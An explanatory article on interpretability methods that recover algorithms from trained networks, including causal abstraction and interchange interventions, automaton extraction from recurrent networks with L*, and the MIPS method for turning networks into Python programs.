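# Extracting programs, equations and causal models from trained neural networks

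## What does it mean to search automatically for the algorithm a network uses?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers instead of written instructions. It turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a table of numbers, called weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The lists produced between input and output are the network's internal states, or activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are right, without anyone specifying how the network should compute them.

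Still, trained networks often do compute in steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes trained weights as implementing "neural algorithms", procedures that transform the activations stage by stage. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these procedures, usually starting with their own guesses. A smaller line of work instead uses a computer to search for a program, an equation or a small causal model that describes what the network does.

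### Why the weights are not yet the algorithm

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that someone can have all of a network's weights, and so be able to compute every activation on every input, without understanding the network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. But training produces millions of weights, and nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog beyond pointing at those weights.

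Lillicrap and Kording think the missing ingredient is compactness. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without losing. Nobody knows a short list of rules for Go, and a network that plays it well may be complicated because Go is. So a search for a network's algorithm can fail either because the search was poor or because no short algorithm exists.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) makes the same point in causal terms. A network's weights and activation functions already provide all the low-level causal facts about it, but people lack an account at what David Marr called the algorithmic level, which lies between those low-level details and the record of inputs and outputs.

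### A person guesses, then tests

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice in three stages. A researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for places in the network that might hold its intermediate results, and runs experiments to check whether they do. Suppose a network adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the researcher proposes that the network does the same and looks for an internal state that holds the sum of the first two.

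Their real test case was a set of logically complex sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. A network built on the language model BERT got 88% right, and its internal states partly followed the tree-shaped logic that the researchers had proposed. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure. The logic was easy to propose in this case because the dataset's makers had used it to work out the correct answer for each pair.

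Much of this work is still manual. *AutoHebb* (2026) describes a method for networks that modify some of their own weights as they run. The researcher retrains simpler and simpler versions of the network to find the smallest one that still performs adequately, records its hidden activity, idealises the components that can be idealised without hurting performance, and reads an explicit algorithm off the result.

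People can propose only algorithms they can think of. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, observe that we can suggest a procedure for two-digit addition because we have mastered it ourselves. We have no such starting point for a network that predicts how proteins fold, because people can't do that task.

Experiments can reveal parts of an algorithm without a complete guess at the whole. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied ESMFold, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. They transplanted internal states from the network's run on one protein into its run on another, to test whether part of the first protein's shape would appear in the prediction for the second. About 40% of the most complete transplants worked. Narrower transplants showed that early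 layers write chemical information, such as electric charge, into a table of amino acid pairs, and later layers turn that table into something like a map of distances. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a language model name more than 8,500 features inside the same network and traced how those features feed into one another. These results are progress, but they don't yet give an algorithm that someone could write down and run.

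A network's algorithm can be hard to find even when the task is familiar. Mathematicians know very well how to combine the elements of a group (rearrangements of five objects, for instance), and small networks can learn to do it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) re-examined two published explanations of such networks and found that they "left much internal structure unrevealed". One of the two, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), had warned that a proposed mechanism is only a theory until someone has tested it thoroughly.

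### Testing a guess by swapping internal states

A high-level causal model is a proposed description of what a network computes. It consists of a small set of named variables and a rule for computing each from others. An intervention sets one internal variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and lets the rest of the computation run. Intervening on a network works the same way, by overwriting some of its activations.

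An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it takes on a different input. The experimenter runs the system on one input, the source, and records the variable's value, then runs the system on another input, the base, with that value pasted in. In the addition example, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), pasting in the source's sum of the first two numbers should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

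A task from psychology illustrates what such a swap can reveal. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal objects: (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The obvious causal model has two intermediate variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", and compares them at the end. In one example, the base input is (A, A, B, C) and the source input is (A, B, C, C).

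| | Left pair equal | Right pair equal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | true | false | false |
| Source (A, B, C, C) | false | true | false |
| Base with the source's left value | false | false | true |

Both inputs give false alone, and the model predicts that the mixture gives true. The experimenter then does the same to the network by running it on the source, copying the activations that supposedly hold "left pair equal", pasting them into the run on the base, and reading the output. If the output flips to true, the network has passed one test. With three kinds of object, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source, few enough to try them all.

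Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The score is based on the idea of causal abstraction. A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network if two procedures always give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network and translate the result into high-level terms. The second is to translate the intervention into high-level terms and run the high-level model with it.

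### How a network with perfect answers can fail

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit for the equality task that shows the problem. One internal variable records whether the left pair is equal. A second computes the answer from all four inputs, and the output copies it. The circuit is right on every input, and anyone inspecting it would find the "left pair equal" variable. But nothing downstream uses that variable, so swapping its value can leave the output at false where the causal model predicts true. If equal and unequal left pairs are equally common, the output differs from the causal model's prediction in half of all such swaps, and the IIA for that variable is 0.5.

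A failed swap can also mean that the experimenter looked in the wrong place. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a tiny network that computes logical AND without error. Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of both. If we run the network on (false, true) but overwrite the first neuron with its value from (true, true), the AND algorithm predicts true. The network outputs false, because its final sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and only sums above zero count as true. If we undo the rotation before swapping, all the swaps give the predicted results. Any conclusion from swaps about whether a network uses an algorithm therefore depends on an alignment map, the function that specifies which part of the network's internal state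 represents which high-level variable.

For a network trained on the equality task, the same researchers found suitable rotations by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks. The model with both equalities reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while the best match to whole neurons, without rotation, reached only 0.73. They also tested an alternative model that stores only which object came first and computes everything else in the last step. This model also solves the task perfectly, so accuracy could not distinguish it from the first, but its IIA in the swaps stayed between 0.49 and 0.55.

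### Four choices that every automatic method makes

People wrote all the causal models in that experiment, and the computer searched only for a match between the models and the network. For the computer to propose the models as well, someone has to choose the hypothesis space, the evidence, the search procedure and the score.

The hypothesis space is the set of all programs, equations or causal models that the method can return. The method can't find anything outside this space, and it may give no sign that anything is missing. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock face with 59 hours. Some of the networks used the Clock, an algorithm that earlier researchers had found, which places each number on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. Others used the Pizza, a previously undescribed algorithm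 that takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. A search limited to the Clock would have returned it even for a network using the Pizza. That answer would have looked plausible, because when the analysis was narrowed to a single circle, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in a Pizza network's output scores, compared with 99% for the Pizza formula.

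Evidence about which algorithm a network uses can come from its outputs alone, from its activations as well, or from its weights. Outputs are the easiest to collect and are available even when the network's internals are not. Activations show what information is present at each stage, and intervening on them shows which information the network uses. The weights determine everything the network computes, but they are very hard to interpret. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that looking at the weights of a network trained on the equality task gives no insight into whether it implements the obvious algorithm.

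A computer can search the space of candidate algorithms by listing them from the shortest upwards, adjusting one gradually by gradient descent, or asking a language model for suggestions. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested the third method on 84 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) whose correct explanations they knew in advance. For each component, an agent looked at the activations, proposed a role, and wrote and ran code to test the proposal. The best language model chose the right role from five labels for 79% of components, and the best at describing whole tasks got 83% of them right. Detailed descriptions of components were weaker, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models usually made sensible first guesses and went wrong later, with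 incomplete test plans or code that failed to run. The guesses may have been easier because these circuits are small, with two components on average.

The score used to rank candidates can't depend on accuracy alone, because a network is a perfectly accurate description of itself. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) makes this point about a network's list of matrices, which formally specifies a computation but not at a sufficiently abstract level. Methods therefore also reward simplicity, for instance by counting the bits needed to write a candidate down, and researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter program. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that follows the equality circuit except on one pair of inputs. Adding the exception to the causal model makes the fit perfect. Leaving it out gives a simpler model, which may predict better elsewhere, and lets researchers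 say that the network makes a mistake on this pair.

### Matching the answers and matching the computation

These choices also determine which claims an extracted program can support. One claim is that the program reproduces the network's behaviour, which is usually measured by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. A much stronger claim is that the program describes the network's internal computation. For that to be true, the program's intermediate variables should correspond to the network's internal states and respond to interventions in the same way. High match accuracy is little evidence of this.

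The one-line program "return (a + b) mod 59" agrees with both Zhong's Clock networks and Pizza networks wherever they answer correctly, but it doesn't describe how either computes its answers. For many purposes the program is enough, since it is short and shows what the network is for. However, Pizza networks are more likely to make errors on pairs of numbers that lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint of such a pair is near the centre, where all the slices meet. A reader can predict where these errors will fall from the Pizza procedure, but not from the one-line program.

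## How is a finite automaton extracted from a recurrent network?

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state. At every step, the same function g computes the next hidden state from the current one and the new symbol: hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). After the last symbol, another function turns the hidden state into an output, such as "accept" or "reject".

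A finite automaton works in much the same way, but it has finitely many states and a fixed table in place of g. To check whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's, an automaton needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It starts in "even", switches on every a, stays put on every b, and accepts the string if it finishes in "even". The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages.

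*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) treats a recurrent network as an automaton with infinitely many states, since its hidden state can be any list of real numbers. To extract a finite automaton, a method has to group those hidden states and treat each group as one state.

### Cutting the hidden states into cells

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used small networks whose hidden neurons took values between 0 and 1. They divided each neuron's range into q equal intervals, so the hidden states of a network with N hidden neurons fall into qᴺ cells. Their program starts in the cell that contains the initial hidden state, feeds in each possible symbol and records which cell the network moves to. It repeats this from each new cell until no more new cells appear. Each visited cell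 becomes a state of the automaton, and each recorded move becomes a transition. A standard minimisation algorithm then merges states wherever this doesn't change the automaton's answers.

Many hidden states can fall into one cell, and the program continues only from the first one it reaches, so the number of cells strongly affects the result. Giles and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton that they had not looked at. For one network with six hidden neurons, q = 2, 3 and 4 all gave the same ten-state automaton, which the researchers correctly guessed was the one that had labelled the strings. Other values of q each gave a different automaton, usually with more than 100 states.

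Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, chose among such candidates by starting at q = 2, increasing q, and keeping the first automaton that fit the training set. In their experiments, this was also the smallest automaton that fit. From one network, they extracted three automata with q = 3, 6 and 8. All three classified the 1,000 training strings correctly, but the larger two made mistakes on other strings. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the smallest automata were wrong on 0.02% of test strings of length 1,000, compared with 4.41% for the other automata that fit the training set and 4.59% for the networks themselves. With only 50 training strings, the smallest automaton had no clear advantage.

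An automaton that classifies strings more accurately than its network is very useful to someone who wants to know the grammar, but it describes the network less accurately because it leaves out the network's mistakes. Omlin and Giles chose among candidate automata by how well they fit the training labels, not by how often they agreed with the network.

### Kolen's objection

Two hidden states represent the same automaton state only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input. Cells instead group hidden states by how close together they are, which doesn't guarantee the same outputs. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* gives two examples of how this grouping can go wrong.

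Kolen's first example is a three-neuron network that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one neuron. Kolen started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps, the network output A for some of the points and B for others, and after 50 the points had spread across the whole region the network's states occupy. However small the cells are, a network like this will eventually separate hidden states that started in the same cell. The extracted automaton then seems to pick its next state at random, even though the network is deterministic.

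Kolen's other example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer records at regular intervals whether the point is on the left or the right, which produces runs of l's and r's of nearly equal length. The sequences from points moving at many different speeds form a language too complex for any finite automaton. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language belongs to an even more complex class. The points move the same way in both cases, so the extra complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle.

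These examples show what can happen, but neither involves a network trained on a regular language. The circle example also depends on pooling many points, since a single point at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a network which robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to correspond to the automaton. Robust learning is a demanding condition. Omlin and Giles found that their networks' internal states became less stable on longer strings, so those networks may not have met it.

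Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants only the automaton and will discard the network. For people who want to understand the network, later methods group hidden states by their functional behaviour, as Jacobsson, Frank and Federici do in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use a method from grammar learning that starts with many separate states and merges those that appear equivalent. It recovered faithful automata from networks trained on all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages over 0 and 1. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) applies a simple version to a network that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Every input sequence gets its own state, and two states are merged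 when their hidden states coincide.

### Learning an automaton from queries

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton without examining hidden states. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the target on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string on which they differ.

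L* keeps a table with beginnings of strings as rows and endings as columns. Each entry records whether the target accepts that beginning followed by that ending. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state until some ending separates them. For the language "even number of a's", the only ending at first is the empty string, and so is the only state. The target accepts the empty string but rejects a, so a needs a state of its own. L* adds it and then fills in the strings one symbol longer:

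| Beginning | Accepted with the empty ending? | State |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | yes | even |
| a | no | odd |
| b | yes | even |
| aa | yes | even |
| ab | no | odd |

The table is now closed. *Learning a DFA*, a set of lecture notes, defines a closed table as one where adding any symbol to a beginning that represents a state gives a string with the same row as some existing state. L* builds the automaton directly from the table. The symbol a switches between the states "even" and "odd", and b leaves the state unchanged. No counterexample exists, so this two-state automaton is final.

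Suppose instead that the target accepts strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. The first table again closes with two states, because the target rejects both a and aa. The resulting automaton wrongly rejects aaa, but L* would stop there without a counterexample. Given aaa as a counterexample, L* adds the ending a to its columns. The target rejects a followed by a but accepts aa followed by a, so the rows for a and aa now differ and L* creates a third state.

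Automata are a convenient hypothesis space because the complete behaviour of a network that recognises a regular language determines a single smallest automaton. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) notes that many query-based learners build on classes defined by Nerode, in which two beginnings belong together if no ending leads to one being accepted and the other rejected. The smallest automaton for a regular language has exactly one state per class, so it is unique apart from the names of its states. It describes only the network's behaviour, since the network might use several groups of hidden states where the automaton has one state.

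*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) points out that queries make an automaton much easier to learn. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. With queries, L* takes time that grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided that something can answer its equivalence queries.

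### Using the network to answer the queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied L* to trained networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, for the first time as far as they knew. Membership queries are easy, since the program can run the string through the network. Equivalence queries are much harder because nobody can test infinitely many strings, and random strings may take a long time to expose a small difference.

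Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton proposed by L* with a second, rougher automaton built from cells of hidden states. At first, a single cell covers all hidden states. The program steps through both automata together, one symbol at a time, and records which L* state goes with which cell.

If the network disagrees with the L* automaton on a string reached in this walk, the string is a counterexample and L* uses it to improve its table. The program may also find that one cell is paired with two different L* states. L* proposes only minimal automata, so there must be some ending that the automaton accepts from one of those states and rejects from the other. The program adds that ending to the strings that led to the cell and runs them through the network. If the network contradicts the L* automaton on any of them, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise, the network distinguishes the strings,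 so the cell is too coarse and the program splits it.

In the even-*a*'s example, the empty string and the string *a* both fall into the initial cell, but L\* has put them in different states. The network accepts the empty string and rejects *a*, as the L\* automaton does, so the program splits the cell and restarts the walk.

A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, draws the new boundary, and each ordinary split adds one cell. The first split is more aggressive, cutting along the neurons that differ most (ten in these experiments), to stop the search from settling too early on a tiny automaton. The user also supplies one accepted and one rejected string, since the search might otherwise end with a single-state automaton.

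This way the number of cells depends on the conflicts the program finds, not on the network's size. Cutting every neuron's range in two would give 2⁵⁰ cells even for the smallest networks Weiss and colleagues tested. When they tried the method of Omlin and Giles on their networks, it often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

### What the extracted automata revealed

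The networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two common kinds of recurrent network. All of them reached 100% accuracy on their training strings.

| Task | Extracted automaton | Agreement with the network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Tomita languages | the correct automaton each time | full match reported | under 2 seconds each |
| Nine random languages with ten-state automata (GRUs) | 10 or 11 states in eight cases, 155 in one | at least 99.8% on average at every length tested, up to 1,000 | up to the 30-second limit |
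| Balanced brackets among letters | correct to nesting depth 8 | 99.98% on training strings | 400-second limit |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between | 118 states | 100% on training strings | 400-second limit |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | 441 states | 100% on training strings | 400-second limit |
| Simple email addresses | 134 states | close to chance on training strings | proposed after 178 seconds |

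The large automata are some of the most informative results. The email network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net" as an email address. The JSON network accepted unfinished lists.

For the digits task, L* proposed exactly the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. Someone who stopped the search there would have concluded that the network had learned the task. After another 85 seconds, the method found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The automaton then grew to 118 states as the method found more such strings.

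Balanced brackets are not a regular language, because checking them requires tracking nesting to any depth. L* therefore proposed a series of automata, each correct to one more level of nesting than the last. Near the end of extraction from the GRU, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. With random strings as the equivalence test, extraction reached only depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM.

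The method guarantees that every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. It also guarantees that the L* automaton is never more complicated than the network's behaviour, because each state exists only where real inputs required it. However, as Weiss and colleagues state, the L* automaton and the rough one may agree with each other and still differ from the network. In a larger set of 54 extractions from networks trained on random languages, 36 ended with exactly the language that the network had been trained on. One stopped at two states for a language that needs five and was a poor match. When an extraction hits the time limit, its last automaton has not passed even the approximate check.

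Other researchers have tried different equivalence tests. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, borrow conformance testing from software engineering and use the current automaton to help choose test strings. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud divide the hidden states with flat boundaries. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) checks a network against a stated requirement while L* is still running, and finds misclassified strings faster than random sampling does. A loop in the automaton can then reveal a whole family of errors. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with KV, a learner that needs one round per state, so they can stop early when no finite automaton can capture the network's behaviour.

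### Networks with graded outputs

Many networks output a number, such as how positive a sentence is, which a weighted automaton can represent but a yes/no automaton can't. A weighted automaton keeps a list of weights, one for each state, and reading a symbol s multiplies the list by a matrix A(s). For a string s₁…sₙ, the output is α · A(s₁) · … · A(sₙ) · β, where α holds the initial weights and β the final ones.

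*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) adapts L* to weighted automata. The table contains numbers, and it is closed when every new row is a weighted sum of existing rows. To find counterexamples, the program fits a regression from the network's hidden states to the automaton's weights and uses it to decide which strings to try first.

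The tests used networks trained to imitate random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1. With one setting of the search, the mean squared error between the extracted automaton and the network was about 0.00044. The extracted automata usually had a few times as many states as the original automata, but ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. The search isn't guaranteed to finish.

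Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, report that L*-style methods don't scale to natural language. Methods that build the automaton from observed transitions do scale, but with a large vocabulary many transitions never appear in the data, which makes the automaton imprecise. Wei and colleagues fill in the missing transitions with an empirical rule.

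State clustering also has new uses. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* groups hidden states to build machines that turn one string into another. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) learns automata from networks whose inputs come from very large or infinite sets, such as lists of decimal numbers. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts small controllers from networks that choose actions with incomplete information, so that software can verify the controllers. MIPS, a system that turns recurrent networks into code, also starts by making their hidden states discrete.

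A state-space model is a recurrent network that updates its hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a term for the input. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) shows how to write any finite automaton in this form if the matrix can depend on the input symbol. To track whether the number of a's is even, for example, let (1, 0) stand for "even" and (0, 1) for "odd". The matrix for a swaps the two numbers, and the matrix for b leaves them unchanged. This proves that such a model can contain an exact automaton, but a trained model may do something else. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) uses learned automata to give these models a better starting point for training.

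### Networks that count without limit

*Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, shows that recurrent networks can learn to process languages that no finite automaton can handle. An automaton extracted from such a network can be right only up to some limit. Okudono and colleagues saw this with a network that scored brackets by their depth of nesting. One search setting produced an automaton that worked to depth one, and a more thorough setting produced one that worked to depth two.

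A richer hypothesis space removes the limit. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts grammars for nested structures, with the opening and closing symbols specified beforehand by the researcher. The method turns each string into a tree that pairs every opening symbol with its closing symbol, then runs a version of L* on the trees. Because it needs only yes/no answers, it also works on transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state to divide into cells.

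Random sampling replaces the equivalence query. At the i-th check, the program draws (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) random trees and looks for a disagreement. With ε and δ both at 0.005, the first check takes about 1,200 trees, and the probability of ever accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than 0.5% of such trees is at most 0.5%. The guarantee covers only trees drawn the same way, which may be very different from the inputs people care about.

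An earlier version of this method, designed for recurrent networks, assumed without checking that the network rejects every unbalanced string. When da Silva and Yovine kept that assumption for a transformer trained on balanced brackets, they extracted exactly the right two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. They then let the learner test unbalanced strings as well, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 (79%). This is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because the learner's own search chose the strings. But it shows that the two-rule grammar described the network poorly, which the restricted hypothesis space had hidden.

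Once the learner took the unbalanced strings into account, its automaton grew from 2 states to 53, and the grammar derived from it had 259 rules, most of them redundant or unreachable. Cleaning up such a grammar is harder than minimising a finite automaton, because languages of this kind don't always have a unique smallest automaton.

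## How is a recurrent network turned into executable code?

A finite automaton lists every state and transition, so it can be very long even when the rule behind it is short. An automaton that keeps a running total of ten numbers between 0 and 99 needs 991 states, one for each possible total. A program can do the same with one variable and a rule that adds each new number to it.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis (MIPS), a method that turns a recurrent network into a short Python program without anyone inspecting the network. MIPS trains a network on a task, simplifies its weights, identifies which bits or integers the hidden states represent, and searches for formulas that connect them.

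In these networks, the update function f, with hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), and the output function g, with yᵢ = g(hᵢ), are small networks without memory. The recurrent network gives an output at every step.

### Finding a small network that works

MIPS searches for the simplest network that can learn the task, rather than starting from an existing one, because a network with no spare capacity should be easier to interpret. Five numbers describe a network's shape: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. The allowed values give about 75 million shapes, which MIPS ranks from simple to complex. The ranking gives the most weight to having fewer layers, then to having a shorter hidden state, then to having narrower layers.

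For each shape it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random starting weights and tests them on 65,536 examples. If none is perfect, it jumps to a more complex shape. After the first success, it searches back down the ranking for the simplest shape where at least one of the five networks is perfect. The network it finds is small but not guaranteed to be the smallest, because the jumps skip many shapes and all five training runs can fail on a shape that could work.

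The hidden state sizes often make sense. For a network that repeats the number from k steps ago, the search arrived at k + 1 hidden numbers, enough to store the current number and the k before it.

### Rewriting the weights without changing the outputs

Even a very small trained network has weights that look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. For example, a network can keep a running total by storing the total itself, or by storing −3 times the total and dividing by −3 at the end.

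Suppose that f is linear, so f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, and that g begins by computing Uh + c. Take any invertible matrix A and store h′ = Ah instead of h. The outputs stay the same if the weights change to match:

W′ = AWA⁻¹, V′ = AV, b′ = Ab, U′ = UA⁻¹.

Substituting the previous state Ahᵢ₋₁ into the new update gives AWA⁻¹Ahᵢ₋₁ + AVxᵢ + Ab = A(Whᵢ₋₁ + Vxᵢ + b) = Ahᵢ. The input to g is also unchanged, because U′h′ = UA⁻¹Ah = Uh. MIPS can therefore choose whichever A makes the weights simplest. It applies five "normalisers" in a fixed order.

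Whitening comes first. It rescales the hidden states so that they spread equally in all directions, purely to make the next calculation more stable.

The second normaliser puts W into Jordan normal form, which is as close to diagonal as a matrix can get. With a diagonal W, each hidden number depends only on its own previous value and the new input. A network that stores the last five inputs, for example, can't work that way, because it has to pass each input from one hidden number to the next. Jordan form allows this by permitting ones just above the diagonal.

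Trained weights are never exact, and tiny errors can change the Jordan form completely. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0) passes a number from one slot to the next when δ = 0. When δ = 0.01, the exact Jordan form instead describes two independent numbers, one multiplied by 0.1 at each step and the other by −0.1. MIPS avoids this by treating deviations below 0.7 as zero, which is a strong assumption that the simpler form is correct.

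Jordan form still leaves some freedom in the choice of A. The Toeplitz normaliser uses this freedom to simplify V so that, where possible, a new input enters each chain of slots at a single place. De-biasing then removes any part of the constant b that W would set to zero at the next step, and adjusts g to compensate. Finally, quantisation rounds every weight within 0.01 of an integer. This is the only step of the five that can change what the network computes.

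If f isn't linear, MIPS calculates W as though the non-linear functions were absent.

### Reading hidden states as bits or integers

The hidden states are still lists of decimals, but a readable program needs discrete variables. MIPS collects the hidden states from many examples and searches them for two kinds of pattern.

The first is a set of tight clusters that can represent bits. When Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. This soon becomes impractical, because three bits allow 40,320 labellings and four bits about 21 trillion.

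The other pattern is a regular grid, or lattice, whose points represent integers. Suppose a network has one hidden number, and it takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, all divisible by 1.5. Each value is therefore a multiple of 1.5 plus an offset of 0.2:

| Hidden value | As a lattice point | Integer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.5 × 1 + 0.2 | 1 |
| 3.2 | 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 | 2 |
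| 6.2 | 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 | 4 |
| 7.7 | 1.5 × 5 + 0.2 | 5 |

The data never included 4.7, the value for 3, but the spacing can be found without it. The starting point is arbitrary, because the same four values could equally well encode 0, 1, 3 and 4 with an offset of 1.7.

MIPS finds the lattice spacing with Euclid's method for greatest common divisors, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder until it reaches zero. Because hidden states are noisy, the remainder never quite reaches zero, so MIPS stops when it falls below a threshold. It tries many thresholds and picks the lattice with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the integers plus the number needed for the remaining errors. This rules out very fine lattices, which fit any set of points but need huge integers, as well as coarse ones that have small integers but large errors.

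With two or more hidden numbers, the lattice consists of repeating cells, and MIPS applies the same idea to their areas or volumes. If f is linear, the hidden state is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by a fixed vector, so MIPS can instead get those vectors directly from the weights.

Michaud and colleagues call these two decoders a Boolean autoencoder and an integer autoencoder. In causal abstraction terms, the decoders supply an alignment map, which a program synthesiser doesn't have if it sees only inputs and outputs. But Michaud and colleagues scored their programs only on outputs, so the benchmark results don't test the map by intervention.

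### Filling in the loop

Once the hidden states have labels, f and g become lookup tables. MIPS then runs a small symbolic regression, searching for the shortest formula that reproduces each table.

For bits, MIPS lists every combination of inputs that gives 1 and joins them with "or". This always works, but the resulting formula can be long. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, MIPS also writes a rule based on how many of them are 1, and keeps the shorter version. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If the function isn't linear, it tries every formula of up to six symbols built from variables, constants and ten operations, such as addition, remainder and absolute value. If nothing fits, it inserts a placeholder, so the program runs but gives wrong answers.

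The formulas then go into a fixed template: a loop that reads one input at a time, updates the variables and records an output.

For binary addition, the finished program has two variables. One is the output bit, and the other is the carry, the "1" that people carry to the next column when they add by hand. At each step, the new output is 1 if an odd number of the two input bits and the old carry are 1. The new carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1. Here is the program adding 3 and 1, with the lowest digit first:

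| Step | Input bits | Old carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output 0, 0, 1 is 4. Engineers call this algorithm a ripple-carry adder. The training examples contained only the numbers and their sums, so the carry had to come from the network's hidden states. Michaud and colleagues also proved the program correct for all ten-bit inputs.

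The effect of the normalisers is easiest to see in a network that adds up the last five numbers. MIPS extracted a correct program both with and without them:

| Variable | Start, without | Update, without | Start, with | Update, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 198 | −b + c + 190 | 0 | x |
| b | −11 | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | 0 | a |
| c | −3 | b − e + 8 | 0 | b |
| d | 483 | −b + e − x + 472 | 0 | c |
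| e | 0 | a + b − e − 187 | 0 | d |
| Output | | −d + 483 | | a + b + c + d + e |

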